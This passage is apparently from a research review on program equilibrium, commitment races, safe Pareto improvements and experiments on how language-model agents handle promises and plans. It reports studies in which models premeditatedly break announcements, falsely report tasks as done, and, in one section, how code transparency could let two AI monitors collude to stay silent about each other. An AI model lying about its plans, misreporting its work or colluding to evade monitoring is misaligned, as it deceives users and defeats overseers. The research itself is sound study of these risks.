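Other designs rely on proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A version called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") searches only for proofs up to a set length. As long as its logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

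Two copies of DupocBot can cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other's search succeeds. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic. For any statement, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If a short enough proof of it exists, the search will find the proof and DupocBot will cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this from the code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that DupocBot cooperates. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that this works for limited searches too, provided the limit is large enough.

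Small differences between proof-based programs can matter a lot. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects, which is DupocBot's rule with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Duclaux and colleagues recently showed that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1. The swap turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must choose opposite acts. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

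Proof-based programs can also fail to recognise cooperation. Lin and colleagues point out that no procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program. Even a simple opponent may cooperate only because its own search found nothing, and proving that a search will find nothing can take longer than running it. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether DupocBot cooperates with some opponents of this kind.

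### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published a "commitment folk theorem" in 2010. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises such results as showing that conditional commitments can support any achievable combination of payoffs in equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could guarantee alone.

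In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can guarantee itself a payoff of 0. Suppose the programs use a shared random draw so that two times in three Row defects and Column cooperates, and the rest of the time both cooperate. Row averages 2.67 and Column averages 0. Each program defects if it finds that the other departs from this scheme. Column gains nothing by submitting a different program, so even this lopsided deal is an equilibrium. Conditional commitment makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to agree on one of many deals, and they will usually prefer different ones.

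### Code that changes, and code that is costly to check

Schlegel and Sun note that program equilibrium is vulnerable if players can modify their code after inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could show a cooperative program and then swap in one that defects. The opponent's program would still cooperate, so the cheater would get a payoff of 3. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the opponent observes, the only outcomes of pure program equilibria are the pure equilibria of the original game, which here means mutual defection. The same problem affects anyone who can only test a program on sample inputs, because the program can behave differently on other inputs. Testing therefore deters cheating only if the program can't distinguish tests from real use.

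Checking may also cost money. Suppose an investor can entrust funds to a trader's program. If the program is honest, each gains $10. If it cheats, the investor loses $10 and the trader gains $20. The investor can pay $1 to simulate the program first. If the investor were certain that the program was honest, they wouldn't check it, and the trader would then gain more by cheating. In equilibrium, the trader submits a cheating program 10% of the time, so a check saves the investor $1 on average, the same amount it costs. The investor checks half the time, so the trader gains $10 on average whether the program is honest or cheats. The investor gains $8 on average. Without simulation, the investor would keep the funds and neither would gain anything, so costly simulation recovers most of the benefit but cannot eliminate cheating. Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied games with this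 kind of simulation in 2023.

### Chicken

Commitment is more dangerous when each side wants to commit to something different. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld use these payoffs:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If neither driver can commit, each may dare one time in six. This is the mixed-strategy equilibrium, and it gives each driver an average payoff of 2.67. A driver who visibly commits to daring before the other acts gets 5, because the other then prefers swerving for 1 to crashing for −9. But if both commit to daring before either sees the other's commitment, they crash.

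Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability *r* that the other is about to commit without looking. If she waits, she can still swerve in that case, and otherwise expects 2.67:

Committing now: (1 − *r*) × 5 − *r* × 9 = 5 − 14*r*

Waiting: *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 2.67 ≈ 2.67 − 1.67*r*

Committing is better if *r* is below about 19%, so two drivers who each think the other is unlikely to do anything rash will both commit and crash.

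A driver makes things worse for herself by learning about the other driver. If she discovers that he has committed, she has to swerve and accept a payoff of 1. And if he knows that she looks before deciding, he can safely commit against her. So each driver has a reason to commit before the other does, and before finding out anything that would make committing look unwise. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the "commitment races problem" in a 2019 post.

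Letting the players read each other's code does not end the race to commit first. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first player and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. A flexible program might demand its owner's favourite slot but give way to any program that always demands the other player's favourite. If each player thinks the other has probably submitted a flexible program, each should submit one that never gives way. The two programs then demand different slots whatever code they read, and both players get nothing.

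### Why updateless agents are not exempt

An agent that follows an updateless theory can commit without a device, but it can still end up in a race to commit first. It follows the plan that looked best given what it knew at some earlier point. In a game of Chicken, if it believed then that most opponents would predict its plan and swerve, its best plan was to drive straight regardless of what it learned later. An opponent that reasoned the same way will also drive straight, and neither will swerve even after learning of the other's plan. A plan to swerve against committed opponents avoids the crash, but it also rewards them for committing.

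Two updateless agents that know they reason exactly alike can do better. If both dare with probability *p*, each averages 3 − 12*p*², which is highest when *p* is zero, so both swerve and get 3. Agents with different designers or different starting beliefs can't count on reasoning alike. An updateless agent must also decide how long to think about its opponents before it settles on a plan. If it thinks long enough, it may work out that a particular opponent is going to dare, which it would have preferred not to know, so the agents race to stop thinking first.

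### Improving every outcome at once

The drivers could sign an agreement to toss a coin to decide who dares. This would give each an average of 3, but a driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 5 and will refuse. Drivers may also pretend to be confident to get a better deal.

A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed *safe* Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave every player at least as well off however the original game would have turned out. The players therefore don't have to agree on what would have happened.

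Sauerberg and Oesterheld give an example in which Column has a third option, to concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0 whatever Row does. Column would never choose it, because swerving always pays Column more. But the total of 8 is larger than the total from any other outcome, and the players can share it if they can make payments. They agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and that they will then act and pay each other so as to produce these payoffs:

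| | Writes "dare" | Writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if Row writes "dare" and Column writes "swerve", Column concedes and Row pays 3 to Column. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both really dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, so the average payoff is −2.

Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives have the same structure as before. In the mixed equilibrium, for example, each still writes "dare" one time in six. Players should therefore write the move they would have made in the original game, and the outcome is at least as good for both as the one they would have reached there. This assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way. A nervous driver might dare more readily when the payoff from a crash is -2 instead of -9.

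In the 2022 proposal, the players send representatives instructed to pursue altered goals, which works only if each side can verify the goals of the other's representative. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) requires only commitments that an observer can check afterwards, so courts or the players' reputations could enforce them. In its main example, two countries dispute part of a seaway. If both claim it by announcement, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy and the other makes an announcement, the one that sends its navy gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send navies, each gets −10.

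The countries can play this game on paper and then carry out an agreed lottery over real acts, including some they would not normally choose. Each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the announcements are worth 3.2 to each country, and a lone navy is worth 5 to the country that sends it and 2 to the other. By this formula, two navies should be worth −4 to each, which is the average result of an even chance of war or joint control. The paper's table gives −5.5, apparently a slip, but even that is better than the original −10.

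### Programs that renegotiate

In work first released in 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe improvements into programs. Each program contains a default program and a rule for replacing bad outcomes with better ones. If the two defaults would clash and both rules select the same improvement, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the scheduling example, two stubborn programs could both select slot 3 to replace a missed meeting.

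A player loses nothing by adding such a rule, provided other programs don't punish willingness to renegotiate. But the players may want different improvements, which recreates the original conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. They prove that, under similar assumptions about punishment, each player is always willing to accept enough outcomes to guarantee both players a minimum. Each player's minimum is the least they get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. They also show that renegotiation can't always guarantee more.

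In Chicken, that minimum is 1 for each driver, which is 10 better than a crash. However, the guarantee assumes that the default programs are fixed. If both drivers knew that renegotiation would turn every crash into 1 each, daring would never do worse than swerving. They might then both dare and get 1 each, down from an average of 2.67 without renegotiation. The paper-and-pencil version avoids this problem by adjusting all the payoffs together.

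### How often a safe improvement exists

To see how widely these methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine acts per player. They looked for safe improvements using several kinds of commitment:

| Kind of commitment | Improvement exists | Only one player can gain | Players favour different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agreed outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 2.7% |
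| Representatives with altered goals | 6.4% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Game on paper | 9.0% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Game on paper, players can destroy some of their own payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Game on paper, with payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 8.4% |

Payments help far more than any other method, but in most of the games where they help, only one player can gain. The other player has no reason to refuse the agreement, but also no reason to put effort into it. Payments also increase the number of games in which the players have to bargain over which improvement to adopt. Random payoffs may not resemble those of real disputes, so the percentages are best used to compare methods.

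Payments alone cannot improve the ordinary game of Chicken, because every outcome except a crash already has the highest possible total, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose involving an outsider, who buys a security from the drivers beforehand. The drivers write down their moves but always swerve in reality, then make payments that give each the payoff those written moves would have earned in the original game. If both write "dare", each gets −9 and the remaining 24 goes to the security's holder. A buyer who expects each driver to write "dare" one time in six would pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67. Sharing that price raises each driver's average from 2.67 to 3. The drivers must sell the security before making any other commitments, since otherwise they could raise its price by committing to dare.

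### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can play program games. They first asked models whether each of 239 existing programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate throughout ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

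They then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against one another. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. In each of ten stages, each agent wrote a program that played ten rounds of a game and could read its opponent's code. Before writing its next program, each agent saw the other's last program and the results. They ran every pairing ten times, using the prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins on a grid.

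The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not earn much more than those opponents did. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which successful types spread, the plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of deceptive agents.

These results are limited evidence about program equilibrium, because players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game by responding to each other's past moves, without reading any code. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and were often variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The agents themselves, however, kept responding to the code they saw between stages. Another model classified the programs and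 judged that only 9.9% of the later ones showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. A one-shot game would better test whether models can write programs that cooperate because of what they read in an opponent's code.

### When transparency helps agents collude

Cooperation between agents isn't always good for everyone else. If a developer uses two AI systems to monitor each other, and each has an incentive to report the other, mutual cooperation means both keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much such agents would need to know about each other to collude in this way.

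One study used eight hand-written programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. When the programs could read each other fully, the prisoner's dilemma had some equilibria with full cooperation, others with none, and one in which both players cooperated 11/18 of the time. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium, always with a probability of at least 1/9.

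In further simulations, each program received only probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. It cooperated if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. When programs required 80% confidence and the information was about how opponents behave, full cooperation was impossible at a transparency of 47%, but at 48% it was possible and every simulated population reached it. Full cooperation required a transparency of 14% when programs required only 50% confidence, and full transparency when they required certainty.

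The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about the proof searches whose results are unknown. If those searches succeed, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. The programs are also much simpler than language models, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights that another agent can't interpret the way it can source code.

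## What language-model agents do with their announced plans

Anyone dealing with a language model usually has to rely on what it announces. These announcements are normally cheap talk, meaning that they do not directly affect payoffs or bind the speaker.

An experiment can record a model's private plan, its public announcement and its act. Dynamic consistency concerns only the plan and the act. An agent that plans to defect, promises to cooperate and then defects has lied, but it has carried out its plan. An agent that plans to cooperate, promises to do so and then defects has departed from its plan. Someone who sees only the promise and the act can't tell these two agents apart.

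### Ten rounds of promises

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents' private plans, announcements and acts. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five for ten rounds, which gave about 126,000 decisions. In each round, every player first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do, what it would announce, and how it would react to the other announcements. The players then announced in turn and chose their acts after seeing all the announcements.

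In three of the games, players choose between two actions. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the diner and costs $8, while a cheap one is worth $5 and costs $2. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more in value and adds only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so each diner gains by switching, whatever the others order. But everyone gets $2 if all five order the expensive dish and $3 if all five order the cheap one. In the El Farol game, going to a bar is worth $10 if fewer than half the players go and −$5 otherwise, and staying home is worth nothing. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1, but all five lose $5 if nobody volunteers. In the remaining games, players choose a number from 0 to 5, such as how many fish to catch from a shared lake.

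How often a model broke its announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97% of them, Claude between none and 62%, and Llama between 10% and 99%. The two-act games show how these figures relate to the private plans:

| Game and model | Broke its announcement | Share of those breaks already in the plan | Act differed from plan |
|---|---|---|---|
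| Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | Over 99% | 0.1% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Claude | 26.7% | 98% | 0.5% |
| Diner's Dilemma, Llama | 98.4% | Over 99% | 0.6% |
| El Farol, GPT-5.2 | 49.3% | 32% | 38.5% |
| El Farol, Claude | 36.6% | 74% | 31.6% |
| El Farol, Llama | 98.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 29.2% | 4.5% | 46.3% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude | 61.9% | 44% | 35.6% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma, Llama | 65.7% | 87% | 9.5% |

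The last column includes rounds in which a model planned to lie but then did what it had announced. Shi and colleagues conclude that most broken announcements are premeditated, and treat GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the exception. But GPT-5.2 in El Farol and Claude in the Volunteer's Dilemma also premeditated fewer than half of their broken announcements.

The gaps between plan and act don't show that these models are dynamically inconsistent. In the Diner's Dilemma, nothing a player hears can change which dish has the highest payoff, and all three models kept to their plans more than 99% of the time. In the other two games, the best act depends on what the others do. A player that meant to volunteer has a good reason not to if three others announce that they will. Its plan may even have been "volunteer unless someone else does", in which case not volunteering is consistent with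 the plan. This would still be a departure in the published figures, which are based only on whether the act matches the single act named in the plan.

Close agreement between plan and act is also weak evidence of resolute choice. The prompt for the final decision repeated the model's private plan and its announcement. A model might follow the plan because it had adopted it, because the plan still looked best, or because it tends to continue in line with its prompt. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation that produces the choice. Removing the plan from the final prompt in some runs would help separate these explanations.

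Agents also depart from their plans in ordinary tasks. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found that agents that alternate between reasoning and acting, a common method, preserved the structure of their declared plans in only 22 to 45% of runs across three benchmarks. They preserved longer plans less often. Software that enforces the declared structure prevents such departures, much as a precommitment device does, but an agent that hits an unexpected obstacle may be right to change its plan.

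### Lies that cost the liar

Breaking an announcement can help the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama players announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, earning an average of $2.99. Groups of GPT-5.2 players announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2.

In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98% of Llama players and 60% of Claude players announced that they would volunteer. No player volunteered in any of the 20 groups of each model, so every player lost $5. A player that believes someone else will volunteer has no reason to do so itself, so the other players have little reason to rely on its promise.

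Models can also become more honest without becoming more cooperative. All the Claude players broke their announcements in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% did so in the second. They kept ordering the expensive dish but began to announce it.

These choices do not establish which decision theory, if any, the models followed. GPT-5.2 chose the expensive dish, which CDT recommends. Llama chose the cheap dish, which EDT could recommend to a player who knew that the other four were copies of itself. However, the prompts described the others only as "other agents", and generosity or poor arithmetic could also lead to that choice.

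### When different models meet

Llama did much worse in the Diner's Dilemma when it played with other models. When a lone Llama player announced first, it averaged $0.82 with four GPT-5.2 players, while they averaged $2.37. With four Claude players, it averaged $0.02, while they averaged $2.62. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. Groups that mixed GPT-5.2 and Claude ordered the expensive dish almost every time, and each player earned about $2.

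Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. The difference in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten, so the other models didn't need time to learn how to exploit Llama. But this explanation fits the all-Llama groups badly, because players there ordered the cheap dish after the others announced the expensive one. Llama may simply tend to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce. Neither explanation predicts the published result that two Llama players grouped with three GPT-5.2 players earned more than them, $4.38 to $1.53.

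One side can earn more than the other without exploiting it. In the El Farol game, a lone Claude player among four Llama players averaged at least $7.40, while the Llama players earned almost nothing. In all-Llama groups, players nearly always announced that they would go to the bar and then stayed home. If they did the same when Claude was in the group, they left the bar to Claude at no cost to themselves.

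### Announcements written by someone else

A few months earlier, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had tested nine models on one-shot versions of the same six games. The experimenters assigned the announcements, told each model what it had supposedly announced and what the others had announced, and then had it choose an act. On average, the models broke 56.6% of these announcements, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

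These percentages need a baseline. Suppose a player ignores its own announcement and just picks the best reply to the others'. If the experimenters assign every possible announcement equally often, this player will break half of them in a game with two acts and five-sixths in a game with six. There are three games of each kind, so its average is:

(3 × 1/2 + 3 × 5/6) ÷ 6 = 2/3

GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its announcements at every group size. The average model broke fewer, so the announcement it was assigned may have influenced it somewhat.

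The models broke their announcements more often when this did not hurt the group. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the others overall, but only 38.4% of those to gain at the group's expense. Another model then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine models, this reasoning usually either didn't mention the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging that the model was departing from it.

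The reasoning may look so unreflective partly because the models didn't make these promises themselves. Assigning the promises gave every model the same opportunities, which makes comparisons fairer, but the design doesn't record private plans. It can therefore measure how much an announcement affects a model's choice, but not whether the model abandons its own plans.

### Promises with no later choice

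A chatbot may promise to send a reminder tomorrow even though it will not run again until the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, distinguish such an "empty" promise from a broken one. A broken promise requires a later point at which the agent could have chosen to keep its word. The chatbot has no such choice, so its failure is not due to a change of mind.

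Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9% of their replies failed, mostly by making an empty promise and otherwise by falsely reporting that the job was done. GPT-6.1 Sol's failure rate was much lower, at 4.4%, mostly because it explained what it couldn't do.

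GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. It was stricter than the human annotators, who agreed with about 69% of its failure labels in a sample of the open models' replies. Without the disputed cases, the failure rate for those models is still at least 31.5%.

A model with a scheduler can bind its future behaviour, but only if it uses the tool when it makes the promise. The open models failed to do this for 7.6% of the promises that needed it, and GPT-6.1 Sol for 1.2%. Telling the open models when they would run reduced their failures from 45.9% to 25% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Explicitly instructing models that had a scheduler to schedule the action or decline the request lowered failures by 4.4 percentage points, but also made them refuse more requests that they could have carried out.

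### Messages and contracts

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared binding contracts with non-binding messages in 1,535 scenarios about risks such as arms races and election manipulation, each structured as a simple two-player game. Unaided, the six models tested chose the acts that were best for both sides together 62% of the time. Adding a contract raised this by only 3 percentage points, the smallest gain of the five methods tested. Messages did at least as well, although a contract should do better if announcements are unreliable. A mediator who privately recommended an act to each side raised the rate by 31 points.

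In the scenarios based on Chicken, crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Models that learned that the other side would swerve often drove straight, and nothing bound either side to the agreement. The "contract" was just a paragraph added to the prompt. The experiment therefore measured how models respond to the description of a contract, and it provides little evidence about agents that are actually bound.

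The wording also affected how often the models cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma scenarios, both sides cooperated only 47% of the time. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, most models defected almost every time. A decision rule inferred from a model's choices under one wording may therefore not predict its choices under another.

### Does it help to be alike?

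A direct test of causal against evidential reasoning needs an opponent whose choice correlates with the model's own. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) set this up by telling models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0 to 100%. A CDT agent should ignore this score and defect, while an EDT agent should cooperate if the score is high enough and is good evidence of what the other player will do.

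Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. Let *s* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice. Where the threshold lies depends on what the other player does the rest of the time:

| Otherwise the other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperate if |
|---|---|---|---|
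| Defects | 2*s* | 1 | *s* is above 50% |
| Does the opposite | 2*s* | 3 − 2*s* | *s* is above 75% |

Models that calculated with the similarity score usually assumed in their written reasoning that the other player would otherwise defect, and occasionally that it would do the opposite. Six of the nine models behaved roughly as these calculations suggest. They always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often because it regarded the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits neither theory, since it cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at higher scores.

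The models that cooperated weren't always responding to evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues also told five of the models where the score supposedly came from, such as an expert exam, moral dilemmas or a set of Newcomb-like questions. The Newcomb-like questions should be especially relevant to how someone plays a prisoner's dilemma, but they led to cooperation at only slightly lower scores than most other sources. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores based on random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored random scores, but when such a score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

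Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers and had the models play one another. On a scale where mutual defection gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation gives each 2, the average payoff was 1.43 with scores from the Newcomb-like questions, 1.73 with scores from moral questions and 1.02 with scores from the exam. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's exam answers and explanations, they rated themselves as far more alike than their answers were, and the exam average rose to 1.62.

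This study gives better evidence about decision rules than the promise games do, because the two theories differ on whether the score matters. But each game involves a single choice. A model that cooperates with its near-twin might still refuse to pay after receiving the termite letter, and the results don't show whether it would keep to a plan made before the letter arrived.

### Money sooner or later

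The discounting agent that paid a trader twice changed its mind as a payment drew near. To test a language model for the same reversal, one can offer it a choice between two payments and then move both dates by the same amount. For example, suppose a model divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.005 × the number of days it must wait:

| Choice | Value of the sooner payment | Value of the later payment |
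|---|---|---|
| $100 today or $110 in 30 days | $100.00 | $95.65 |
| $100 in 365 days or $110 in 395 days | $35.40 | $36.97 |

This model takes the sooner payment in the first choice and the later one in the second. With a constant discount rate, it would never switch.

In several studies, the sooner payment is always available immediately. *EconEvals* (2025) offers models $100 now or a larger sum later, and estimates the interest rate that best fits their choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also offers the sooner payment today, and finds that most models' choices don't vary with delay and reward size as normal discounting would require. These designs can measure how patient a model is and how orderly its choices are, but they can't detect a reversal.

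Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimate that language models discount the future several times less steeply than people do. They also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline that only the smaller payment could meet. About half the time, Qwen3-4B chose the payment that would arrive too late, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Several commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An order effect like Qwen's could look like a preference reversal if an experimenter changed both the dates and the order of the options.

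Even a model that clearly reverses its choice might be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model says it gave impatient answers by applying research findings on human discounting. That explanation may not be accurate, but the training data do contain many descriptions of people changing their minds in this way. A stronger test would have a model choose between two future payments, let it act on the choice, and offer it a chance to switch when the sooner payment fell due.

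Such a test would also need to check that the model answers equivalent questions consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a described person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms, and what change in price would make that person indifferent between two offers. No single set of values fitted both kinds of answer, even after averaging over repeated questions. A model this sensitive to how it is asked about a choice may appear to reverse a plan when only the question has changed.
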